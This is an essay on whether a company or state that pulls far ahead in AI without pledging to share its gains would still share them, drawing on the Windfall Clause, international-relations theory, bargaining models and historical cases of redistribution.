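# Why an AI Leader That Made No Pledge Might Still Share Its Gains

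## Who an uncommitted leader is and what it could share

Artificial intelligence could make a small number of companies, and the states that host them, far richer and more powerful than everyone else. Researchers and some AI companies have proposed ways to spread those gains. Under some of these proposals, developers would promise now, before anyone knows who will come out ahead, that the winner will give away part of its gains.

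A promise of that sort binds only those who make it. If ten companies are competing, six sign, and one of the other four wins, the pledge delivers nothing. What the rest of the world receives then depends on what the winner wants and on what others can still do to it. Such a winner is an *uncommitted leader*, a company or state that gets far ahead in advanced AI without having promised to share the gains.

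There is some reason to expect that the leading AI firm will have made no pledge. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the best-known proposal for a pledge, observes that company directors owe duties to their shareholders, so a firm should become less willing to sign as its prospect of enormous profits rises. The paper uses this point to defend signatories against the charge of boasting about their future size, but it also implies that the firms most likely to win are the least likely to have signed. The paper concedes, too, that investors might prefer firms free of the obligation, which would give non-signers an advantage in raising money.

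### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI firm would sign a binding contract to donate a portion of its profits if they became extremely large. A shorter version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), describes a windfall as profit that no firm could earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The full 2020 report roughly defines it as annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, which is everything the world economy produces in a year. Unlike a threshold in dollars, a share of world output would keep its meaning if AI made the whole economy several times larger.

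The obligation rises in brackets, much as income tax does. O’Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and expect that better ones exist:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Portion of the profit in that bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the worked example, a firm earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is forecast to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total for the year is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits.

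No company has come close to earning profits equal to 1% of world output. Apple's profits in 2018 equalled about 0.06%, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only firm the researchers could place above the lowest bracket. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, puts even the most profitable company several hundred billion dollars short of the 1% line.

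A firm would agree to this mostly because the promise has a low expected cost on the day of signing. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, that obligation has an expected present cost of about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. For a firm that has already reached that profit, signing would cost the full $488 billion a year.

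No major AI company had committed to the Windfall Clause by 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of one doing so at 1%, in response to AABoyles's (2020) question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*.

Companies' more recent offers look different. In October 2026, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was among the companies exploring ways to share profits. A gift of shares has the advantage of not requiring a windfall first. But the proportion stays at 5% however large the company grows, whereas under the illustrative brackets a firm earning 2% of world output would give about 10%, and one earning a tenth of world output would give about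 18%.

OpenAI once had an arrangement closer to the Clause. It capped investors' earnings, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a restructuring completed in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) and left the nonprofit in control, holding shares then worth about $130 billion. The same survey lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies.

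States have made even fewer measurable commitments. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues from the research group GovAI, notes that China's Global AI Governance Initiative names "shared benefits" as one of three fundamental principles, and that a US partnership announced in 2024 came with $100 million for AI access and training in developing countries. Neither the initiative nor the partnership specifies what share of its gains the state would give to others if it won.

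So commitment comes in degrees. A company that has pledged 5% of its shares is still an uncommitted leader for the rest, and a mission to benefit humanity doesn't specify how much the company will share, with whom or when.

### How far ahead the leader is

"Winning" can mean quite different things, and what a leader has to fear or hope for from other people changes with each.

A *market leader under ordinary law* has the largest profits in the industry, perhaps the largest in history, but governments can still tax it and courts can enforce its contracts. The Windfall Clause assumes this kind of leader, since someone has to be able to sue if it does not pay what it promised. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that size alone would not violate American antitrust law, which forbids monopoly power only if the holder has also behaved anticompetitively.

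A *dominant actor that still depends on others* can outspend or outbuild any single rival but needs things that others control. The United States is already a small example. It had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China because, as Dennis and colleagues explain, the supply chain for those chips runs through several countries. An actor in this position can get most of what it wants but has to bargain for some of it.

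Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a *decisive strategic advantage* as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. A leader with this advantage would no longer have to bargain. They think it "not at all clear" that AI could give anyone such an advantage. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it would accept, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Foreign governments might still come to fear such an advantage, and could act on that fear whether or not it was well founded.

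Patell and Guest warn that if powerful AI brings massive growth, sums that look very large today may look trivial to the state that holds the AI. A fine or a lost deposit that would deter a government now might not deter it then. For the same reason, sharing a sum that looks large today would cost that state a smaller part of its wealth.

A signed contract also becomes harder to enforce as the leader's power grows. Any firm that owed large sums under the Windfall Clause would be among the most powerful agents in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might use its money and technology to defeat legal challenges or to bribe and threaten officials. An early pledge is therefore most dependable when the winner is only a market leader, and a fair comparison between an uncommitted leader and a signatory has to allow for the chance that the signatory doesn't pay.

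It may also be hard to tell whether the leader is a company or a state. Patell and Guest expect that a government could buy strategic capabilities from a company that remains independent, or could become much more closely entangled with it. Foreign observers may see a company as part of a dominant state even if its own regulators see an ordinary market leader. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

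### Money, access and power

The simplest thing to share is money, through cash payments, company shares, or contributions to a fund. Recipients can spend it on whatever they need most.

A leader can also share access by letting people use its AI systems, and products built on them, free or below the usual price. The term "sharing" is more useful for what a leader gives beyond what it would have sold, since every leader would qualify if profitable sales counted. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the GovAI report, note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. Benefit-sharing schemes might be redundant if markets spread the technology anyway. For a great many people, cheap commercial access may matter more than any fund.

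The third thing a leader could share is power, by giving others capabilities or decision rights that reduce its own dominance. Examples are the means to build rival AI systems, or a binding vote on how the leader develops and uses its most advanced systems. *Benefit-sharing*, by contrast, means giving others money, goods or access to AI without greatly changing who holds power.

The Windfall Clause is purely a benefit-sharing proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it distributes profits and leaves control of the technology in private hands. Even in the version where a firm pays in shares, the shares would carry no votes.

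Access also usually falls on the benefit side, because the provider can switch it off. Dennis and colleagues found that, as of January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Syria and North Korea. They also worry that a country that builds its plans around shared AI and then loses it could end up more vulnerable than if it had never been offered access.

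The boundary between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry in places. The GovAI researchers include a category of development resources, such as computing power, data and technical expertise. Subsidised computing time for a university laboratory is a benefit, but enough computing power to train a competing frontier model is power if the leader cannot take it back. A large, irrevocable endowment can also be power, since it will buy chips and engineers. Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the leader can withdraw what it gave and whether the gift makes the recipient better able to refuse the leader's demands.

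### The leader's own citizens and everyone else

Plans to "share AI wealth with the public" often cover the public of only one country. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, which are government-owned investment funds. Politicians and executives had proposed several similar schemes over the preceding year, and Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected some large public pension plans to profit from the AI boom long before any of those schemes took effect. All of these would give Americans a stake but would give nothing to a farmer in Bangladesh.

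Ordinary taxation has the same limit. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that taxes on a windfall would overwhelmingly benefit the citizens of the country that levies them. Other countries would need their own way to tax the winner, and not all could find one. This is one of their main reasons for preferring a contract with worldwide reach.

A leader might be tempted to share its gains only at home, because each payment would be larger and people abroad do not vote in American elections. The $488 billion in the worked example comes to more than $1,400 a head if divided among some 340 million Americans, but about $60 if divided among eight billion people. The smaller payment would still do far more for someone very poor than the larger one would for most Americans.

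*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses US figures to model when a government could fund payments out of automation, but cautions that the calculation does not give the headquarters country the only legitimate claim on a leading firm's profits. Workers, users, people whose writing and images became training data, and suppliers of energy and raw materials in many countries all helped produce those profits. This is an argument about what a leader owes, but it gives people abroad no way to collect, whereas a leader's own citizens can vote, strike and tax. Sharing at home is therefore weak evidence that a leader would share with the world.

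### Early pledges and later motives

An *early pledge* is a commitment to share that someone makes before anyone knows who will win. A *later motive* is a reason for the winner to share that applies after it has won and doesn't depend on a promise.

Uncertainty makes an early pledge cheap, as the $649 million figure shows, and lets rivals insure one another against losing, an argument that Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) develops. It may also help in court. Judges in Delaware, the legal home of many large American corporations, allow corporate gifts that are "reasonable", and they take guidance from a federal tax rule that lets companies deduct donations of up to 10% of taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a judge should assess the Windfall Clause by its expected cost at signing, so that a much larger payment decades later would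 still be lawful. The directors of an uncommitted leader could not use that argument, and would have to defend the full size of the gift to shareholders who could see exactly what it cost them.

A later motive has to be strong enough to outweigh that visible cost, but it can apply even to a winner that refused every pledge. There are four main candidates. A leader may share so that other states accept its lead instead of forming a balancing coalition, in which weaker actors combine to check a stronger one. A company may share to avoid expropriation, in which a government takes its assets or profits through nationalisation, forced transfers of shares or special taxes. Voters, workers and others at home may press the leader to spread its gains. And the people in charge may want others to benefit, whether or not anyone can force them to share.

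## The case that a leader shares to win other states' acceptance

A state that gets far ahead in AI will still want other governments to enforce its export controls, keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and leave its data centres alone. Threats work only while the leader keeps up the surveillance and force behind them, and governments that obey out of fear look for ways to stop obeying. A government that benefits from the leader's arrangements will do much of the policing itself. On this view, a leader shares because winning consent costs less than coercion, and the richer AI makes the leader, the more easily it can afford to share.

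### What a victor does with a windfall of power

The best-developed version of this argument concerns states that have just won a major war. In *After Victory*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2001) describes victory as a sort of "windfall" of power, which the winner can use in three ways. It can dominate the other states, using its strength to win each dispute over who gets what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states accept.

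The third course requires the winner to address weaker states' fears that it will dominate or abandon them. While either fear persists, these states have reason to arm or look for allies elsewhere. So the winner offers to join institutions that limit how it can use its power, and to give up some immediate gains. In return, the other states commit to rules that suit the winner, at the time when it has the most influence over what those rules are. If the rules last, they continue to benefit the winner after its advantage has shrunk.

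The weaker states' reason for agreeing is less obvious, since they could hold out for better terms later if they expect the winner to decline. Ikenberry argues that they agree because the bargain protects them while they are most exposed. He compares the result to a constitution, which limits what a party can do with an election victory. The losers can accept defeat because they know they won't lose everything and their defeat won't be permanent.

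A large gap in power makes the trade easier because the winner has more to offer and the others have more to fear from having no agreement. Democracy also helps, since outsiders can see how a democratic government reaches its decisions and can lobby it. Ikenberry thinks that the absence of democracies limited what Britain could build in 1815, and that the United States in 1945 came closest to the full pattern.

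His victor mostly gives up freedom of action. It may also give money, as the United States did in the Marshall Plan, but it wins acceptance by sharing some of its power. An AI leader following the same logic would offer other governments some say over how it uses its systems, and might offer very little money.

There are reasons to be cautious about this argument. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, describes its subjects as "non-predator" states, so it is a poor guide to a winner that would enjoy plunder. Realists, who explain international order by the distribution of power, also offer a simpler explanation, in which the strongest state keeps order with bribes and threats for as long as it has the means. Ikenberry counters that America's allies did not turn on it when the Soviet Union collapsed, although many realists expected them to. One realist reply is that American power had become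 so great that resistance would have been pointless. If so, a sufficiently dominant AI leader could win acquiescence without sharing its gains. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) revisits the theory in light of events including the Iraq War and the rise of China.

### Why coalitions form against threats

If the weaker states do not acquiesce, they may form a coalition to balance against the leader. Scholars disagree about what provokes such a coalition. The traditional view is that states combine against the strongest state. Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, argues that they combine against the most threatening one, which depends on a state's power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and what others believe it intends. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he applied this idea to alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states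 were more likely to join together against a threat than to side with it.

A very powerful state might therefore avoid provoking a coalition against it by seeming harmless. In *American Primacy*, Walt (2002) gave roughly this explanation for why other countries had made only modest efforts to check the United States, which was far from the other major powers and did not seek to rule their regions. He thought benevolent conduct would weaken the tendency to balance against a dominant state but never remove it, so such a state has to keep reassuring others instead of declaring its good intentions once. He also thought the effort was worthwhile even for a country with little to fear. In *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"* (2002), he wrote that the United States would find it harder to achieve positive ends if other states were "resentful or fearful". In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*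 (2026), Walt wrote that nobody should be surprised by how the world was reacting to Donald Trump's threats.

AI would make it harder for a leader to reassure other states. A large lead adds to a state's power and probably to its ability to attack, and distance gives little protection against a cyberattack. Generosity can change only what those states believe about the leader's intentions.

Gifts may not change those beliefs much. Walt's study of the Middle East also examined foreign aid as a cause of alignment and found it relatively unimportant. This makes sense if governments judge a state's intentions by what it gives up. A payment that the leader barely notices is consistent with almost any intention, including conquest. In 2002, Walt advised Washington to refrain, in most cases, from using large-scale force unless at least one other major power would join in. Following that advice would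 have required the United States to give up something it valued.

Some states might build up their strength even if they don't expect the dominant power to attack them, because they want a foreign policy of their own. Christopher Layne, another international relations scholar, calls this "leash-slipping". A government could want its own AI industry for the same reason. Cheap access to the leader's models would not satisfy it, because the leader could withdraw that access.

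### The offers AI writers have in mind

Proposals for *strategic benefit-sharing* apply this reasoning to AI. The leader, usually assumed to be the United States, would give other states some of AI's benefits in return for something it wants. An ally might get monitored access to the best private models in exchange for stopping weaponised AI from spreading within its borders. A country that makes essential parts for AI chips might get military protection in exchange for a secure supply. A rival might get defences against biological weapons if it halted its riskiest projects and stopped trying to steal the leader's models.

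A rival that is asked to close its own frontier programme may want more than a share of the gains. If the leader later went back on the deal, the rival would have given up its programme for little in return. A leader that wants such a large concession may have to share power as well, perhaps through votes on how it uses its most advanced systems.

In GovAI's 2025 report, Dennis and colleagues identify three kinds of motive for sharing AI's benefits across borders. They describe two as altruistic, spreading economic growth and helping poorer countries shape their own technology. The third is geopolitical, and it is the only one that would move a leader that cared only about its own position. Such a leader might share to recruit partners for its export controls, draw other countries into its preferred safety rules or win foreign markets for its companies. Trump administration officials, for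 example, have presented the spread of American AI abroad as a way to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should first build a healthy lead in *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. America would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He expects them to agree because they would have no better option. America would make the offer to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage its projects.

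This is a real later motive, but it may not last long. Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of a couple of years would let America destroy a rival's nuclear forces without taking significant casualties. Sabotage is a danger only before that point, and he himself writes of a "limited window" in which rivals would be tempted to strike. After that, the reason he gives for making the offer no longer applies. Rivals could foresee this, which gives them grounds to doubt that the sharing would continue.

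### A pact that enforces itself

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out mathematically when a deal between a leader and a laggard could last with nobody to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

Their model has two states, one of which starts some number of discoveries ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to fund research. Research sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery could produce transformative AI. The state that gets there first benefits in every later period, and the other is harmed in each of those periods.

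Ordinary discoveries also have value. If only the leader has a discovery, it earns the full value each period, but if both have it, they split the value equally. So sharing a discovery halves what the leader earns from it from then on.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends for good and they go back to competing. The leader gets certain victory and fewer accidents in return for its discoveries, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research.

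The pact enforces itself if both states prefer it to what would follow a breach. A laggard that is close behind would rather race, because it has a decent chance of winning, while one that is far behind would rather take free technology. The leader, by contrast, is keen to share with a close rival to stop it from racing, and has much less reason to share with a distant one. Stafford and Trager give an example in which an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth −4. The pact holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard would break it if the leader were only one ahead, and the leader would break it if it were three or more ahead. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

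Raising the stakes can make cooperation easier. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in the model and nothing else changes, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to give anything away. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that falls far enough behind will drop out without the leader sharing anything. If they are worth a great deal, no gap is large enough to prevent a race. The main exception to the rule that leaders don't share with distant rivals is a laggard whose accidents would do enough damage. The leader will share technology to stop that laggard's research however far behind it is.

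Cash payments work in some versions of the model, but a laggard that takes them and stops researching falls further behind every year, until the leader can stop paying without fearing a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment fails because the laggard can keep the money and race anyway. Shared technology avoids both problems because it leaves the laggard able to resume the race.

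This makes it harder to argue that a leader would volunteer something like the Windfall Clause for strategic reasons. A payment is most likely to continue if it preserves the recipient's ability to make trouble, and money given to a state that is falling steadily behind doesn't preserve that ability.

The model's requirements for verification are less strict. Stafford and Trager tried one version in which the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly researching, and another in which the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. The pact survived in both for some parameter values. For instance, secret research is not worth the risk if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely to do serious harm.

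The pact ends when the leader reaches transformative AI. The leader does not share that last discovery, and neither state has any further moves. The model therefore explains why a state would share while it is winning, but gives it no reason to share anything new once it has won. Ikenberry, by contrast, expects a bigger gap to make a bargain easier. His victor wants other states' cooperation for decades after winning, whereas the winner in the model needs nothing more from the loser.

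Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union originally negotiated little more than a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of these countries could build a weapon within ten years. The superpowers gave way, and by the time the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, it included a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology.

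Historians disagree about how much of a bargain this was. Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that Washington had not committed to helping countries that signed and was willing to help some that hadn't signed. Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. The negotiations are good evidence that states close to a dangerous technology can extract concessions from those that already have it, but weaker evidence that the concessions kept those states from building bombs.

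### Fear of a preventive attack

The laggard in that model can only race, but a real laggard could also attack. A leader that feared an attack would have another reason to keep its rivals content.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why an attack might be rational. They start from the usual assumption of people who favour a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. To do that, it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence by preventing a rival from striking back. A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the system was finished. It might judge that a limited cyber or conventional strike on data centres or chip factories would not lead to all-out war. Katzke and Futerman add that some American rhetoric gives China and Russia good reason to worry.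 They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2024 called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a doctrine of deterrence on this danger in their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it, and that this expectation would deter such bids, much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear war. They called the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction".

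In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a project at the research organisation RAND, Mazarr doubts that the threat of attack is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for starting one. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small and uneven steps, so a rival would never face a single moment when it had to choose between attacking and submitting.

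These objections are stronger against a large open attack than against covert sabotage, which needs fewer targets and less certainty. Though sceptical about preventive attack, Mazarr accepts that a government could act rashly if it wrongly believed that a sudden defeat was coming. He sees a case for reassurance, and recommends that America and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and that America show restraint in how it uses new capabilities.

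But a leader can offer this kind of reassurance without sharing any wealth. Cheaper medicines will not make a government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent feel much safer. Katzke and Futerman's own remedy is a verified agreement that nobody builds superintelligence. Mazarr emphasizes resilience most, which includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so that an attack would fail. For a leader worried about sabotage, hardened facilities and better cybersecurity may cost less than sharing its gains, and they don't depend on other states being grateful.

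### Countries with nothing to trade

A leader that shares its gains to win acceptance will share them with the states whose refusal would hurt it. China could race the leader or attack it, and Taiwan could withhold chips. Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and most of these people's governments can do none of these things. Those governments have no advanced AI programme to give up, and a coalition against the leader would hardly be weaker without them.

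Strategic motives can even work against these countries. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state may hold back valuable technology for security reasons, as it does with export controls on chips, and may use what it does share to push weaker governments into policies they don't want. Poor countries have more to bargain with while two powers are competing for their markets and support than they do once an uncommitted leader has won and has no competitor to outbid.

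Weaker states might still benefit from terms that stronger states negotiate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology to every country that joined, including many that could never have built a bomb, although the superpowers worried most about the states closest to building one. An AI treaty could work the same way if the more capable lagging states insisted on terms that applied to every member. But a leader trying to keep its costs down would rather settle with each of those states privately.

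## The case that a leader shares to avoid seizure and unrest at home

A leader's own public can hurt it in ways that most foreign governments can't. If the leader is a company, voters can elect politicians who tax it heavily, local officials can refuse it permission to build, and in the worst case the government can take it over. A company that expects this may prefer to share part of its gains early, while it can still choose how much to give and on what terms. If the leader is a state, its rulers could decide to share early for similar reasons, to avoid a revolt.

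A leader that fears seizure or unrest has a reason to share even if nobody in charge is generous. That reason should get stronger as the leader gets richer, because a larger fortune is more tempting to take. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports heavier progressive taxation on moral grounds, but he also warns the world's billionaires that if they don't back a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Wilkins (2026) reports in *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared* that by June, tech billionaires such as Mark Cuban were increasingly worried that the backlash against AI could turn into revolution.

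### Why an elite would give away power

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who governed much of Western Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who then used it to tax the rich. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich did this to prevent revolution. The puzzle is why the rich didn't just pay the poor and keep their power.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite controls the government and sets the tax rate each year, and everyone receives an equal share of the revenue. The poor majority can revolt, which always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. The poor would gain from a revolt only in dangerous years, which come at random. In quiet years, the elite therefore sets the tax at zero.

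The elite can respond to a dangerous year by handing out money. But the poor know the payments will stop when the danger passes, and the elite can't commit to continuing them. Extending the vote solves this problem because the poor can then set the tax themselves, even in quiet years. The model assumes the elite can't later take the vote back.

Some invented numbers show why the frequency of danger matters. Suppose a poor person earns 40 a year. Redistribution at the highest workable tax rate would raise this to 64, and a revolution would raise it to 56 permanently. Income counts for 10% less with each year of delay. If the elite pays the full transfer only in dangerous years, and half of all years are dangerous, the policy is worth about as much to the poor person as a steady 53 a year. The poor would do better by revolting, so the elite has to give them the vote. If four years in five are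 dangerous, the same policy is worth almost 60 a year, and the elite can stay in power by paying the transfer.

So an elite gives money to a public that can threaten it nearly all the time, but gives power to one that can do so only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe, and the labour movements in Britain and France were weaker.

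By the same logic, an AI company that faced angry voters at every election might calm them with regular payments. If it faced only one brief surge of anger, people would have less reason to believe the payments would last. The company might then have to give up something it couldn't take back, such as voting shares or seats on its board.

The British evidence fits the model quite well. Riots came before the Reform Acts of 1832 and 1867. Earl Grey, prime minister at the time of the first act, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson argue against the rival explanation that the elite's values had changed, because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden democratised long after Britain and France. They accept that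 changing values probably explain votes for British women, which did little to redistribute money from rich to poor.

This evidence comes mostly from historians' accounts of four European countries. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that the American record is more mixed. This is a significant gap in the evidence because so many leading AI companies are American.

Elites that share early may also keep their power for longer. Under threat from communism, South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter over the next few years. Neither became a democracy until much later. Even where elites accept democracy, it may not last, since the rich lose most from it where inequality is greatest. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this gives the elite in a very unequal society a reason to mount a coup.

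### Once the company has built

A government can also demand more from a company once the company has invested. Raymond Vernon described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and it became known as the *obsolescing bargain*. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain how it works in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. Before a mining company digs, it can choose between countries, so governments offer it generous terms. After it has dug, it can't take the mine elsewhere, so the government can raise taxes, add conditions and eventually seize the mine. The government is more likely to do so if profits turn out far higher than anyone expected, or if local firms learn to do the same work.

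Researchers used the theory to explain why developing countries nationalised so many foreign-owned mines and oil concessions in the 1970s. In 1971, Chile took over the copper businesses of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott, which had cultivated allies inside and outside Chile, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got nothing. Giving other people a stake in the business seems to have reduced Kennecott's loss without preventing the seizure, though this compares only two companies.

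The theory has been less accurate for manufacturers, especially in high technology. A government that wants a company's next product has a reason to treat it well. In Mexico, foreign carmakers gained bargaining power after building their factories, because local firms came to depend on them and the government wanted more of their technology.

An AI company is partly like the mine and partly like the car factory. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2% of US GDP. No company can move a data centre and its grid connection to another country. But a government that seized one without the engineers would own computers that age quickly and have nobody to build the next model. It would probably do better to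 leave the company running and take a share of the profits. Heavy taxes and forced transfers of shares are therefore more plausible threats than a full takeover, at least while the company still needs its engineers.

Vernon wrote about foreign companies. A company's home government also has jurisdiction over its founders, its headquarters and many of its shareholders, but the founders and shareholders can vote, fund candidates and lobby.

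### What a gift has to achieve

A gift to the public can work like an insurance premium. Suppose that a leader faces a 40% chance of losing half its gains. It keeps everything 60% of the time and half the rest of the time, so it keeps 80% on average. Now suppose that giving away 5% would cut the chance of the loss to 25%. The leader would keep 87.5% of the remaining 95%, or about 83% of the original gains. All the numbers here are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer:

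| Share given away | Chance of then losing half | Share kept on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 80% |
| 5% | 25% | 83% |
| 5% | 35% | 78% |
| 10% | 25% | 79% |

A 5% gift pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of loss to below about 32%. If the chance had started at 10%, the same gift would break even only if it removed the risk completely. A leader that especially feared a large loss, or losing control of the company, would give away somewhat more than these averages justify.

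A gift might not reduce the danger by that much. A government can't bind itself to stop taking, just as Acemoglu and Robinson's elite can't bind itself to keep paying. Voters could accept the 5% this year and elect someone who taxes the company next year. A large gift might even convince them that the company could afford more.

A company may also be tempted to let its competitors pay. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single player, but if the public is angry at the whole AI industry, one company's generosity protects its competitors too. This gives companies a reason to prefer arrangements that bind all of them, such as an industry-wide tax or the 2026 proposals for every leading company to give up some equity. An uncommitted leader far ahead of its competitors would be less tempted, because most of the gains at risk would be its own.

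### Which threats still work on a very powerful company

Taxes could take the largest share of a leader's gains, but a rich leader can fight them. In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. ABC News reported in *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) that opponents raised about ten times as much money as supporters. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin contributed more than $100 million. The tax on a $2 billion fortune would have been $100 million, and Brin's fortune is many times larger, so his contribution was well worth making financially if it had even a modest effect on the result.

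It may not have decided the result. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, notes that Californians have long used the ballot to reject or limit taxes. The state's Democratic governor and Planned Parenthood also opposed this one. Supporters say they may try again in 2028. A recurring threat like this makes regular payments worthwhile for a leader.

The billionaires' other defence was to leave. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page began cutting ties with California before the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich can similarly move their capital into activities that the government can't tax. The easier this is, the less the poor can gain through taxation, and the harder it is to prevent a revolution by offering them the right to vote. Escaping a national tax would be much harder for a company than leaving one state would be for its founders.

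A national government might not want to press the leader very hard. The research institute Data & Society (2026) attributes almost all US economic growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in data centres. Amodei thinks this ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies and creates bad incentives. According to *AI First* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Climate and Community Institute, federal policy allowed three companies to avoid $50 billion in taxes in 2025.

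Courts can order a company to pay damages, but they also protect it. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, but not when it levies an ordinary tax. This is another reason for a company to fear taxes more than nationalisation.

Licences could be more powerful, because a company can't earn much from a model it isn't allowed to release. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes letting the US government block models that pose unacceptable risks. But he would limit that power to four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and add safeguards against political favouritism. Under those rules, officials couldn't lawfully delay a safe model's release to make its developer share more money.

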